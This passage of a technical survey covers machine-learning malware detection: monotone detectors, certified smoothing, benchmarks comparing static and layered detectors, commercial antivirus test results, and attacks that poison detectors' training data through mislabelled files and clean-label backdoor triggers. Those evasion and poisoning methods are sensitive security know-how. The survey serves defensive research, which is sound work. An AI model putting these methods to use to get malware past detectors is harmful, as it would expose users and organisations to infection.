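The features must also never decrease when bytes are added to a file. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, point out that histograms, such as EMBER's byte statistics, do not meet this condition. If 10 of a file's 100 bytes have a certain value, their share is 10%, but adding 100 bytes with other values reduces it to 5%. The count stays at 10, so a detector could safely use the count instead.

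They also prove a converse, that any robust detector is equivalent to a monotone one on suitably transformed features. For example, the detector's verdict can itself be a feature, with the value 1 if the detector flags a program and 0 if it does not. If no change available to the attacker can turn a 1 into a 0, this feature is already monotone. Developers therefore lose nothing in principle by using only monotone detectors, but the result does not provide a way to find features that also separate malware from harmless programs.

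In practice, the restriction reduces accuracy because signs that a program is harmless can no longer lower its score. A backup tool and a piece of ransomware may both read and encrypt many files, for example, but a monotone detector cannot use the backup tool's reassuring features to clear it. Herzog and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Incer and others, who trained monotone gradient-boosted trees on Windows programs and accepted a drop of about 13% in the detection rate in exchange for security.

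Gimenez and colleagues also found a large drop in detection performance. They chose 40 features that an attacker without the source code would find hard to reduce, such as the numbers of sections and imported functions. None of their attacks evaded a monotone network using these features, but its ROC AUC was only 0.690, compared with 0.899 for an ordinary network. The ordinary network also resisted every attack in the test, though without a guarantee. Choosing features carefully may therefore provide much of the practical benefit.

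### How MalSets reduces the cost

MalSets, the detector that Herzog and colleagues developed, applies the monotone restriction only to the last step. A text encoder $e$ first turns each string $s$ in an Android app into 3,072 numbers, and a small network $\phi$ reduces these to 200. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps the highest value across all the app's strings and computes the score as a weighted sum:

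$$r_j(S)=\max_{s\in S}\phi_j(e(s)), \qquad f(S)=b+\sum_{j=1}^{200} w_j\,r_j(S), \qquad w_j\ge 0$$

The offset $b$ is constant and the weights $w_j$ are never negative. Adding strings can only raise a maximum or leave it unchanged, so the score cannot fall. MalConv also keeps maxima, but its later layers can lower the score when a maximum rises. The non-negative weights, which form the "monotone head", prevent this.

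By contrast, suppose a detector adds up its evidence, giving one suspicious string 3 points and one harmless-looking string −2, and flags apps that score at least 2. An app with only the suspicious string scores 3 and is flagged. If the attacker adds the harmless-looking string, the score falls to 1 and the app gets through.

Suppose MalSets represents the suspicious string as (3, 0) and the harmless-looking one as (1, 2), with head weights of 1 and 0.5. The suspicious string alone again gives a score of 3. With both strings, the maximum in each position gives (3, 2), and the score rises to 4. The first position stays at 3 because the new string's value there is only 1. If the second weight were −1, adding the harmless-looking string would lower the score from 3 to 1. Taking the maximum keeps the suspicious string's value of 3, but the head must also be monotone to ensure that added strings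 can't lower the score.

Herzog and colleagues tested MalSets on the 224,965 Hypercube apps over the 30 test months described earlier and updated each detector with 400 new labels a month. Five families of attack added as many as 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. Two chose the code at random, two used queries to the detector, and one was a white-box attack adapted to each model. The table shows each detector's F1 on unaltered apps and the success rate of the white-box attack on malware that the detector had originally caught.

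| Detector | F1, no attack | White-box attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | 0.375 | 100% |
| DeepDrebin with non-negative weights | 0.131 | 0% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.381 | 100% |
| Monotone gradient-boosted trees | 0.239 | 0% |
| DRMD, the best earlier detector | 0.436 | 100% |
| MalSets with an ordinary head | 0.481 | 96.5% |
| MalSets | 0.384 | 0% |

None of the five attack families evaded MalSets, as follows from the proof, so the experiment is mainly useful for measuring how much the monotone head reduces F1. F1 fell by about a fifth, from 0.481 to 0.384, but MalSets still slightly outperformed DeepDrebin and the ordinary trees, which have no such protection.

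All these scores are low, and drift explains much of that. In the first half of 2022, which Herzog and colleagues used for tuning, MalSets had an F1 of 0.769. The drop in F1 between then and the test period is much larger than the drop from the monotone head.

Max-pooling contributes less to the result than the design suggests. A version that instead summed the 200 numbers over all strings reached an F1 of 0.363 and was also impossible to evade, because the small network's outputs are never negative. Most of the gain over the monotone DeepDrebin probably comes from leaving the earlier layers unrestricted. Training settings also matter. MalSets scored only 0.658 in the tuning period when trained with DeepDrebin's settings.

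Using every string in an app also helps. If a harmless app contains all the strings of a malicious one, a monotone detector must score it at least as high. Herzog and colleagues report that this problem affects 32% of malware when the detector uses a vocabulary of 10,000 strings, but 3% when it uses all strings. The choice of text encoder seems to matter little. In the version with an ordinary head, three older encoders did about as well as OpenAI's, including one that hashes short sequences of characters.

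Whether MalSets is the better choice depends on how common such attacks are. Without an attack, the version with an ordinary head detects malware considerably better. Herzog and colleagues also simulated an attacker who alters all malware, and made the altered apps available for the monthly updates. The ordinary head then learned to resist many of the changes. The attack's success rate fell to 24.5%, and the ordinary head's F1 was 0.367, close to MalSets' 0.384. When the attacker kept altering each app until the detector was too confident to select it for labelling, the ordinary head's F1 fell to 0.303.

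The guarantee covers only additions. If an attacker encrypts a suspicious string or hides the code that contains it, the string disappears from the set and the score can fall. Renaming a component has the same effect, because it removes one string and adds another. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can remove and obfuscate features, but leave both outside their threat model. They also applied precomputed changes to the feature lists instead of building each altered app.

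### ERDALT and changes that replace content

Gimenez and colleagues designed ERDALT to handle some changes that a simple monotone detector cannot. If an attacker replaces a call to one Windows function with a call to an equivalent one, the count for the first function falls by one and the count for the second rises by one. A detector that gives weight to the first count can then lose evidence, but the sum of the two counts stays the same, so it is safe to use.

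ERDALT learns such combinations from examples of attacks. For each example, it compares the features before and after the change and records the difference $\delta$. Its first layer is a matrix $W$ that forms weighted sums of the features, and training pushes every entry of $W\delta$ to be zero or higher. The rest of the network is monotone. If an attacker applies a series of known changes $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n$ to a program with features $\mathbf{x}$, then

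$$W\Big(\mathbf{x}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i\Big)=W\mathbf{x}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}W\delta_i\;\ge\;W\mathbf{x}$$

so the score cannot fall, however many changes the attacker combines.

The proof assumes that the attacker can make only a finite set of feature changes and that the developer knows all of them. In practice, the same change often affects different programs differently, and new attacks appear. Gimenez and colleagues therefore call ERDALT "empirically robust" rather than certified.

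The detector was trained with 1,033 altered files and then tested with eight black-box attacks on 200 malicious programs that it had correctly flagged. The table compares detectors that use EMBER's features. The last column gives the share of programs that none of the attacks disguised.

| Detector | ROC AUC | Resisted all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 0.916 | 82.0% |
| Monotone neural network | 0.874 | 71.5% |
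| ERDALT | 0.930 | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | 0.855 | 100% |
| Random forest with adversarial training | 0.976 | about 95% |
| Random forest without fragile features | 0.952 | 100% |

The monotone network did worse than the ordinary one on both measures, because the values of many EMBER features can fall when an attacker adds content. ERDALT's first layer corrected most of this. When Gimenez and colleagues added that layer to an ordinary network, robustness rose from 82% to 91%. The rest of ERDALT's gain came from the monotone restriction.

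However, an ordinary random forest did better than ERDALT in the test when it was trained only on features that none of the example attacks had lowered. It had a higher AUC and fully resisted the attacks. Neither result is a guarantee, since each attack had only 60 seconds per file and an attacker who spent longer might succeed.

### Certificates for small changes

Randomised smoothing can protect against a limited number of added, changed or removed bytes. The detector makes many copies of a file, deletes or masks random bytes in each, classifies every copy and takes a majority vote. If only a few bytes have been altered, they are missing from most copies and have little influence on the result.

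The certificate follows from this. Suppose the detector deletes each byte with probability $q$ and classifies a share $P$ of the copies as malicious. If an attacker inserts $k$ bytes, a copy loses all of them with probability $q^k$. Such a copy is indistinguishable from a random copy of the original file, so at least a share $q^kP$ of the new copies still count as malicious. The verdict is safe if

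$$q^k P > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

For bytes the attacker changes in place, a similar argument gives the stricter condition $P-(1-q^k)>\tfrac{1}{2}$, which also works for masking. The detector can only estimate $P$ from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

With $q=0.99$ and $P=0.95$, the first condition covers up to 63 inserted bytes. Covering 4,000 would require deleting at least 99.98% of the bytes, even if every copy of the original counted as malicious. A copy of a one-megabyte file would then contain about 170 bytes on average. Covering a megabyte of added content would leave less than one byte of such a file on average, which is too little to classify. A smoothed detector may still resist larger changes than its certificate covers, but this is not guaranteed.

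This limit matters more for malware than for images, because attackers can make much larger changes to a program. Ponte and colleagues' benchmark includes attacks that add megabytes to a file.

Another version, de-randomised smoothing, divides the file into chunks, classifies each one separately and counts the votes. With fixed chunks, it needs no random copies and the certificate is exact. Changing a chunk can at worst switch its vote from malicious to harmless, which reduces the lead of malicious votes over harmless ones by two. A malicious verdict is therefore safe if this lead is more than twice the number of chunks the attacker can change.

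For example, a one-megabyte file has 31 chunks of 32,768 bytes, counting the last partial one. If 25 are classified as malicious and six as harmless, the lead is 19, and an attacker can change any nine chunks without altering the verdict. But adding content at the end creates new chunks, and 20 of these, or about 655,000 bytes, could change the verdict if they all looked harmless. Inserting content near the start could have a larger effect, because it shifts the boundaries of all later chunks. Voting by chunks may also miss trojans, since a small amount of malicious code inside a large legitimate program could be outvoted even in an unaltered file.

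Smoothing can also reduce ordinary accuracy, since the detector classifies incomplete files. In their 2023 experiments, Lucas and colleagues tried a simpler defence that masks a quarter of a program's executable bytes. It reduced the success rate of the moved-code attack from 86% to 65%, but it also lowered the detection rate at a 0.1% false positive rate from 96% to 56%.

Ponte and colleagues measured the effect of full smoothing on several networks, and the table shows two of them. The robustness score is the area under the curve of detection rate against the size of the change, scaled so that 1 is best. The times are approximate, calculated from the published speed scores for an ordinary processor.

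| Network | Version | F1 | Robustness score | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | Original | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| MalConv | Random deletion | 0.96 | 0.14 | 1.7 |
| MalConv | Random masking | 0.92 | 0.05 | 2.4 |
| MalConv | Fixed-size chunks | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| BBDnn | Original | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| BBDnn | Random deletion | 0.98 | 0.61 | 3.0 |
| BBDnn | Random masking | 0.67 | 0.62 | 2.4 |
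| BBDnn | Fixed-size chunks | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.01 |

Smoothing lowered the robustness score of both networks. This does not contradict the certificates, because the score covers changes up to the largest any attack produced, and most of those are far larger than a certificate can cover. The smoothed versions were too slow to attack directly, so Ponte and colleagues tested them only with files prepared against other detectors. That probably favoured the smoothed versions, so their lower scores are still discouraging.

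The comparison is somewhat uneven because the smoothed versions used a plain majority vote, while the originals used a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate. Smoothing also helped some weaker networks. With fixed-size chunks, AvastConv's robustness score rose from 0.01 to 0.19 and NGramConv's from 0.06 to 0.15, but both remained far below the 0.79 that BBDnn scored without smoothing.

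## Detectors compared and combined in layers

Most studies measure accuracy, ageing, resistance to evasion or speed separately, on different files, so their results are hard to compare. With EXE-Bench, Ponte and colleagues measured all four for the same 30 static detectors. In a separate study, they combined static, behavioural and signature-based detection in one system, which is closer to what companies sell. Independent laboratories test commercial products, which score so high that the results seem to contradict much of the research.

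### Thirty static detectors trained on the same files

EXE-Bench covers gradient-boosted trees that use EMBER's features, four neural networks that read raw bytes, one that reads programs as images, and 24 smoothed versions of the raw-byte networks. Ponte and colleagues used 749,986 programs from the first EMBER dataset, all from 2017 or earlier. They randomly assigned 80% of the programs to training, 10% to validation and 10% to testing.

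Each detector gets four scores between 0 and 1. The test score is F1 on the held-out files, usually at a false positive rate of 1%. The score over time is F1 on files dated January 2019 to April 2022. Ponte and colleagues divided these into ten four-month periods and weighted each period by its number of files:

$$T = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\,F1_i$$

The robustness score, used above for the smoothed networks, reflects detection across increasingly large changes. The speed score is $e^{-t}$, where $t$ is the average time per file in seconds on an ordinary processor. A detector that takes a tenth of a second scores 0.90, and one that takes a second scores 0.37. The overall score is the plain average of the four scores.

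| Detector | Test F1 | F1 on later files | Robustness | Speed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees on EMBER features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| BBDnn (first 100 KB of bytes) | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| MalConv (first 2 MB of bytes) | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| ResNet18 (grey-scale image) | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

The trees came first overall and BBDnn a close second. On the test files alone, all four detectors look almost interchangeable.

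### Why detectors with similar accuracy differ so much

The test files are a random sample of the collection that supplied the training files. A detector can therefore raise its test score by learning any pattern that separates malicious from harmless files in that collection, even one that disappears a year later or that an attacker can easily hide. The other scores depend on which patterns the detector has learned.

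Content copied from harmless programs can outweigh the malicious features that MalConv detects. The same content changes EMBER's byte statistics but leaves the imports and many header fields unchanged, which probably explains much of the trees' advantage. ResNet18 failed even against the weakest attacks, which only overwrite the old DOS header or insert a small block after the headers. Ponte and colleagues suggest that these contiguous blocks disrupt the image network's filters.

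Detectors that are accurate on later files do not necessarily resist altered ones. NGramConv, the smallest network, had the second-best score over time (0.70) but a robustness score of only 0.06. Ponte and colleagues suggest that headers change more slowly than code and data, and that classifying a file in fixed-size chunks gives the headers more weight. Their results hardly support the second suggestion, since chunking lowered the score over time for BBDnn, MalConv and NGramConv, and raised it only for AvastConv, whose original version had scored 0.03.

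The scores over time are also imprecise. The later files come from a different collection, so the trees' drop from 0.99 to 0.78 may partly reflect the new source. The detectors' F1 rose and fell from period to period rather than falling steadily, which fits that explanation. The dates come from timestamps inside the files, which malware authors can fake. VirusTotal's dates were no better, because only a third of the files were on the site and 45% of those had first appeared there after the dataset's collection date.

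Weighting each period by its number of files stops a tiny sample from distorting the result. If a detector has an F1 of 0 in a period with two files and 0.8 in one with 100, the area under time is 0.4, but the weighted score is 0.78. But a large period can dominate the weighted score. The first four months of 2022 contain 18,864 of about 43,500 files, so they receive 43% of the weight.

### Whether engineered features still win

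Ponte and colleagues conclude that detectors still need features designed by experts. The trees had the best score, or tied for it, on everything except speed. They took about 0.14 seconds per file, mostly because of feature extraction, compared with 0.02 for BBDnn and MalConv. Extracting the features of 600,000 files and training the trees took about seven hours, compared with almost 20 hours for MalConv. Once the features exist, retraining the trees takes four minutes.

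The overall lead of 0.01 over BBDnn means little by itself, because it depends on giving each score equal weight. If speed were excluded, the trees would lead by 0.86 to 0.81, and BBDnn with random deletion, one of the smoothed versions, would rise from 22nd place to fourth. A company that scans files on fast servers might reasonably prefer a ranking without speed.

BBDnn's robustness score needs careful interpretation because the network ignores everything after the first 100 kilobytes, and attacks that add whole sections often place much of the new content beyond that point. BBDnn did better than the trees only when attacks added several megabytes, most of which was probably outside its window. The short window does not protect against attacks that move a program's existing content. Such attacks worked against a similar network in *Adversarial EXEmples*.

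The trees' score of 0.80 does not mean they would stop 80% of attacks either. Most of the files that Košťál and Jureček altered evaded an older version of these trees, though some of those files may no longer have worked. EXE-Bench used 5,000 unpacked programs and three kinds of attack that add or overwrite content, so it did not test the effect of packing.

Three groups of detectors were either missing from the comparison or given an easier test. The smoothed networks were tested only on files prepared against other detectors. They still performed worse than the trees, so this advantage does not weaken the case for engineered features.

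Leaving out transformers matters more. Ponte and colleagues cite earlier work in which transformers were about as accurate as byte networks but took 6.7 times as long as MalConv to classify a file. If that ratio held on EXE-Bench's processor, a transformer would take roughly 0.14 seconds, no longer than the tree models. The main obstacle was the memory needed to train them.

The benchmark also has no adversarially trained detectors, because training them would have taken too long. Judging by the results of Lucas and colleagues, adversarial training could raise MalConv's robustness score above 0.18. It might not help much against attacks that add megabytes, though, because their version of MalConv missed most ordinary malware after training on large amounts of added content.

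The benchmark also contains no neural network that uses EMBER's features, so the trees' success could come from the features, the trees or both. LAMDA, the Android study described earlier, suggests that the features matter more, since a neural network and boosted trees using the same features lost accuracy about equally over time.

The training set was also old and, by industry standards, probably small. Ponte and colleagues limit their conclusion to datasets of about 600,000 training files, and networks that learn from raw bytes may benefit more from extra data than trees do. EXE-Bench also gives only one figure per detector, so a second training run could reverse small differences. AvastConv had a test F1 of 0.78 and its version with random deletion had 0.97, which suggests that the original's training went badly. There is good evidence that engineered features beat the tested byte networks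 on files from later years, but it is too limited to show that they will beat newer or larger networks.

### A three-layer system in 37 versions

Companies rarely rely on one detector, so Ponte and colleagues built a layered system called OBELISK. Its signature layer has 236 public rules for known malware and a list of hashes for 2,648 Windows system files. The team had discarded every rule that flagged a harmless training file. Files that match nothing go to boosted trees that use EMBER's features, and some then go on to Nebula, the transformer that reads emulator reports.

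In the standard version, the trees have one cut-off. Files that score above it count as malicious, and all others go to the emulator. Almost every harmless program therefore passes through all three layers, and the average time per file was at least four seconds. Nearly half of the test files were malicious. On most computers almost all files are harmless, so the average would be closer to the full eight seconds that emulation takes, unless the list of known harmless programs were much longer.

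The other 36 versions use two cut-offs, so the trees can clear a file as well as flag it. There are three designs, each with 12 pairs of cut-offs. With the strictest pair, the trees settle only files that score at most 0.0001 or at least 0.9999. The loosest pair is about 0.037 and 0.963. The first design trains each model on the full training data. The second trains the trees only on files that the signatures could not settle. The third does the same and also trains Nebula only on files that the trees could not settle. The third design therefore needs less emulation, with 59,461 training reports at the strictest cut-offs and 3,373 at the loosest.

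The version with the fewest training reports detected about 96% of the malware at a false positive rate of about 1%. It was the fastest to train and among the fastest in use. Sending fewer files to Nebula raised the detection rate because Nebula was less accurate than the trees. An extra layer helps only if it correctly classifies the files that reach it. In the versions with two cut-offs, the trees classified about 80% of the test files by themselves.

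Ponte and colleagues recommend different versions for different needs.

| Main need | Recommended version | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness, with time to spare | Standard, with one cut-off | At least four seconds per file |
| Fast decisions, with ample resources for training | Two cut-offs, all training data, medium setting | More than 100 hours of training |
| A balance of all four | Two cut-offs, reduced training data, medium setting | Not the best on any measure |
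| Lowest computing cost throughout | Two cut-offs, reduced training data, loosest setting | Least protection once a file gets past the trees |

The accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high for new malware. The test malware dates from April 2022 or earlier, but Ponte and colleagues collected the signatures in April 2025, so some signatures may have been written with knowledge of the same programs. The researchers also left out files that the emulator could not process. A company would have to label such files malicious or benign, and either choice would add errors.

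### The layers under attack

To measure robustness, Ponte and colleagues altered 700 malicious files, 100 from each of seven types of malware, by adding sections from harmless programs or appending extra bytes. They considered attackers with four levels of knowledge: nothing about the system, only the signatures, only the static model, or both. For each file, they counted the result of the attacker's best available alteration.

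In the standard version, signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks if the attacker did not know them, but only about 25% if the attacker did. Knowing the static model made no difference to the share that signatures stopped. Material from harmless programs sometimes triggers a malware rule, and attackers who knew the rules avoided adding such material, so the drop doesn't mean that they could hide everything the rules had recognised in the original malware.

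The results on unaltered files support this reading. The signature layer correctly classified about 13% of all test files, which is at most 28% of the malware. That is close to the 25% of attacks it still stopped, so much of the initial 75% probably came from attackers triggering rules by accident. Keeping signatures secret helps, but Ponte and colleagues note that products often store them on the user's computer, where an attacker may be able to extract them.

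The standard version was the most robust against almost all attackers. It has one cut-off, so a file that the trees fail to flag still has to get past Nebula. Adding a lower cut-off lets an attacker get a file cleared at once by pushing its score low enough, which is easier when that cut-off is looser. Among the versions with two cut-offs, however, the most robust used intermediate settings rather than the strictest ones. The best version with reduced training data had a detection rate for altered files that was, on average, less than 10 percentage points below that of the standard version.

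Nebula helped only when Ponte and colleagues had trained it on all the reports. After training on only 3,373 of them, it stopped almost none of the attacks that had got past the other layers. It would probably have missed the same malware in its original form, because adding content that a program never uses should not change the program's behaviour. Training a last layer only on uncertain files saves time, but the training data then includes little of the malware that an attacker can disguise as clearly harmless.

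Attacks also slow the system down, even when they fail. Added content makes files larger, so feature extraction takes longer, and altered files that pass the decision trees may need emulation. Ponte and colleagues plan to study whether attackers could overload the emulator this way.

Ponte and colleagues aimed all these attacks at the signatures, the static model or a substitute for it, because querying the whole system would have meant waiting for the emulator each time. They then tested the resulting files on the whole system. An attacker who could query the whole system would do at least as well, and one who changed the malware's behaviour might also evade Nebula. The robustness figures are therefore upper limits, although the comparison between versions is still useful.

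### What independent antivirus tests report

Commercial products do much better in public tests than most research detectors. In March 2026, the testing laboratory AV-Comparatives ran 20 consumer products against 10,000 malicious files (*Malware Protection Test*, 2026). It scanned each file without an internet connection and then with one, which gave products access to their makers' cloud services. Finally, it ran any file that a product had not yet detected. A product passed if it blocked the malware or reversed all the changes the malware made.

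| | Detected offline | Detected online | Blocked in the end | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 20 products | 91.2% | 96.8% | 99.79% | 14 |
| Lowest | 56.1% | 88.2% | 99.09% | 2 |
| Highest | 98.6% | 99.1% | 99.98% | 54 |
| Microsoft Defender | 89.2% | 98.1% | 99.93% | 3 |

Adding layers reduced the share of malware that products missed, on average, from 8.8% offline to 3.2% with cloud access and 0.21% after the malware was run. The final scores do not show how much the products' components on the user's computer differ. Panda's product detected 56.1% of the files offline and blocked 99.17% in the end, but it also raised 54 false alarms, the most of any product. Half of the products use technology from Avast, Avira or Bitdefender, so they are not fully independent.

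AV-TEST, a German laboratory, found similar results in March and April 2026. *The best security solutions for Windows 11* (Selinger, 2026) reports that eight of 14 products detected all of more than 12,000 malicious files. Most products raised no more than two false alarms on 1.5 million harmless programs. That is a false positive rate of about 0.0001%, one ten-thousandth of the 1% that Ponte and colleagues allowed.

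The laboratories gave these scores to whole products, which can also look up a file in the cloud, match it against signatures or stop it once it starts to do harm. A product could therefore score nearly perfectly even if its neural network missed most of the malware, as long as another part caught it.

These tests also use fairly familiar malware. AV-Comparatives chose recent, widespread files and stopped collecting them at the beginning of February, about a month before the test. *Total Protection 1.37* (2026), AV-TEST's report on one product, describes the large reference set as widespread malware discovered in the last four weeks. AV-TEST's test of business products, *16 security solutions for Windows 11 clients in companies*, notes that vendors should already have known the reference samples, which had been circulating for days. Such samples are a fair test of whether a product protects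 people against common threats, but a much weaker test of whether a learned detector can recognise malware that nobody has yet identified.

To make the test harder, AV-Comparatives groups similar files so that one common program does not dominate, and removes some of the oldest files that every product detects. But a file can enter a test only after someone has recognised it as malware. The challenge files in EMBER2024 come from before that point, as every VirusTotal engine missed them at first.

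The false positive rates are low for a similar reason. Many of the harmless programs are presumably well known, so a product can recognise them from an allowlist. AV-Comparatives notes that false alarms can be more common offline, when cloud allowlists are unavailable. Kaya and colleagues' 17% detection rate on endpoints and the laboratories' 99.8% can both be right, because the 17% was measured on files that other defences had failed to classify, and the 99.8% on common malware with all the layers working together.

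Both laboratories also run smaller tests with newer threats. AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026) has 200 cases. A product that blocked them all could still miss about 1.5% of similar threats, seven times the average miss rate in the larger test.

Tests with targeted attacks come closer to measuring what a determined attacker could do. AV-Comparatives' *Advanced Threat Protection Test 2025* (2025) subjected eight consumer products to 15 attacks each, all of which tried to give an outsider control of the computer. Each product stopped between 12 and 15 attacks, and the average was 89%. Of the 105 detections the laboratory assigned to a stage, 67 came before the malicious program ran and 38 came during or after its launch, so behavioural detection contributed substantially.

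The average probably overstates how well consumer products perform in general, because vendors could opt out and most did. AV-Comparatives says that many consumer products do not protect effectively against such attacks, and it gives an award for stopping as few as five of the 15. Consumer products did better in AV-TEST's *Cyberattacks ransomware and infostealers hijacking a Windows automation tool*, where seven of eight stopped every attack in ten scenarios. The third laboratory, SE Labs, tests products against both public threats and targeted attacks based on well-established techniques, according to AMTSO's *SE Labs Q2 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026).

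Unlike the research on evasion, none of these results measures what happens when an attacker repeatedly alters a file to get past one particular product. The tests also used very few attacks, so even a product that stopped all 15 could miss up to about 18% of similar ones.

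## Poisoning the data a detector learns from

An attacker can also influence what a detector learns. Security companies train on tens to hundreds of millions of files, largely because harmless software is so varied. They often get these files and their labels from platforms such as VirusTotal, where anyone can submit a program. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) points out that attackers can use these platforms to get their own files into the training data. Companies can check only a small share of the files themselves. Concept drift makes the problem worse because detectors have to be retrained, and each retraining brings in new files from strangers.

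Attackers can poison a detector's training data in two main ways. In the first, the attacker gets antivirus engines to mislabel files, and the detector learns from the wrong labels. This can lower its overall accuracy or make it misjudge one chosen program. The second is a clean-label backdoor, in which every label is correct. The attacker submits harmless programs that all contain the same trigger, and the detector learns to treat the trigger as a sign that a file is harmless, so malware containing it can get through.

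### Wrong labels

Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Under Siege*, tested whether an outsider can cause wrong labels. They added inactive traces of known malware to 160 harmless Android apps and submitted them to VirusTotal. All 160 were flagged, by an average of 13 out of 62 engines. No engine flagged any of 20,284 apps they had repackaged without these traces. The researchers had VirusTotal delete the 160 apps and simulated the rest of the attack on their own data.

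The detectors were trained with Drebin's features on about 33,000 apps, including some harmless apps labelled as malware. The table shows their detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Mislabelled share of training set | Gradient-boosted trees | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| 1% | 96.0% | 91.4% | 88.3% |
| 5% | 95.1% | 86.5% | 77.7% |
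| 10% | 94.1% | 74.6% | 56.6% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 57.3% | 46.7% |

The trees held up much better than the neural network. Lan and colleagues credit boosting, but boosting can also fit wrong labels, so the explanation is uncertain. The network's training may have mattered more, because the network went through the data up to 5,000 times, giving it many chances to memorise wrong labels.

The largest losses also required a lot of mislabelled data. Half the apps were harmless, so mislabelling 20% of the training set meant mislabelling about 40% of the harmless apps. Mislabelling 1% of the training set had little effect except at a very strict threshold. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.1%, the network's detection rate fell from 54.9% to 43.3%, but the standard deviation across repeated runs was 13.5 points.

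An attacker needs far fewer files to make a detector misjudge one program. Lan and colleagues labelled five slightly altered copies of TikTok as malware and added them to the training data, where they made up 0.015% of the set. At a false positive rate of 1%, the linear model and the trees then flagged the real TikTok in every run, and the neural network did so in 80% of runs. Detection of other malware barely changed. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, five copies had no effect on the trees or the linear model, so a strict threshold gives some protection. The researchers tested only one app, and they altered feature values instead of building the copies.

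Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, extended this kind of attack to Windows and to both false positives and false negatives. They changed files slightly so that antivirus engines reversed their verdicts but the input to learned detectors barely changed. The targets were 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs, and 13 antivirus engines supplied the labels. After training on the poisoned data, eight detectors of various designs misclassified an average of 92% of the targets. Their average F1 on ordinary files was 97.4% before and after poisoning.

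The paper's figure of 0.06% poisoned training data is per target. With 60 targets at once, poisoned files made up 3.7% of the data. In separate single-target tests on the WannaCry ransomware and a component of Kaspersky's antivirus product, 0.06% was enough to make all eight detectors misclassify the target.

In a smaller trial on VirusTotal, altering harmless programs raised their average number of detections from 0 to 25.9, enough for most datasets to count them as malware. Altering malware lowered its average from 52.4 to 29.4, so it would still have received the correct label. An attacker can therefore probably damage a harmless program's reputation this way, but the trial did not show that malware can get a harmless label.

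### Correct labels and a hidden trigger

A clean-label backdoor has two goals. Let $f$ be the detector trained on clean data, $f_b$ the poisoned one, and $T(x)$ the file $x$ with the trigger added. The attacker wants

$$f_b(x)=f(x)\ \text{for ordinary files}, \qquad f_b(T(x))=\text{harmless}\ \text{for malware}$$

The first condition means that an ordinary accuracy test will not reveal the attack.

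Severi and colleagues gave the first full demonstration on malware detectors. They added a trigger to 6,000 harmless files, 1% of EMBER's training set. Gradient-boosted trees then detected less than 3% of the malware with the trigger, though they had detected all of it before. Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. A neural network was generally harder to poison, but the strongest attack also reduced its detection rate on malware with the trigger to below 1%.

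These results apply to an attacker who can set any feature to any value found in harmless files. The attack was feasible but much less reliable on real Windows programs, where the researchers could consistently control only 17 of the 2,351 features. The trees then still caught 56–83% of the malware with the trigger, depending on the version of the attack. Adding the trigger also damaged some of the malware, so only 61–66% of the successfully altered samples remained malicious in a sandbox.

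A trigger that works for any malware leaves a fairly large trace in the model. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) reasoned that malware authors have little interest in protecting anyone else's programs, so they designed a trigger to work only in combination with traits shared by one malware family. They tested it on a neural network trained on Android apps, targeting ten families in turn. With the trigger added, 74–98% of the chosen family's malware evaded detection, but so did 9–66% of other malware. The trigger was least selective for families that resembled other malware.

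For three of the families, Yang, Chen and colleagues repeated the test with triggers made from real app code, and 79–93% of the malware evaded detection. The attack still worked when the training data included correctly labelled malware from the same family. But the main tests assumed that the attacker had all the training data. When the attacker had only a tenth of it, the success rate for one family fell from 95% to 49%.

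Two studies tested other detectors. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) used gradient-boosted trees, and *RAMP* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used MalConv and MalConv2. The table compares their results with those for the family-specific trigger.

| Study | Detector | Training data poisoned | Malware with the trigger that got through | Performance on ordinary files |
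|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Chen and colleagues | Neural network, Android | 0.1% | 74–98% | F1 of 0.92–0.93, as before |
| Utomo and colleagues | Trees, EMBER and EMBER2024 | 1% | Up to 99% | Accuracy about 98% |
| Xin and colleagues | MalConv | 1% | 65–73% | Accuracy 98.7%, was 98.8% |
| Xin and colleagues | MalConv2 | 1% | 14% | Accuracy 98.7%, as before |

The highest success rates are a poor guide to how well a typical attack works. In Utomo and colleagues' tests on the 2018 edition of EMBER, success ranged from 6% to 99% with the same amount of poisoned data. They also changed only lists of features and did not build altered programs.

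Xin and colleagues altered real programs, but they checked only that the files had a valid structure and did not run them. They report a success rate above 90% against MalConv, but the averages over five training runs were 73% and 65% for the two versions of their attack, with standard deviations of about 20 percentage points. An older trigger tested in the same paper got 65% of malware past MalConv2 at the same poisoning rate, so MalConv2's low figure does not show that it resists poisoning in general.

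### Filtering the training data

The most direct defence is to find the poisoned files and remove them before training. Severi and colleagues tried three ways of doing this. An isolation forest splits the data at random again and again, and treats files that quickly end up alone as outliers. Clustering looks for suspiciously tight groups of similar files. Spectral signatures, a method from image recognition, finds the direction $\mathbf{v}$ in which the files' features vary most and gives each file the score

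$$s_i = \big((\mathbf{x}_i-\bar{\mathbf{x}})\cdot\mathbf{v}\big)^2$$

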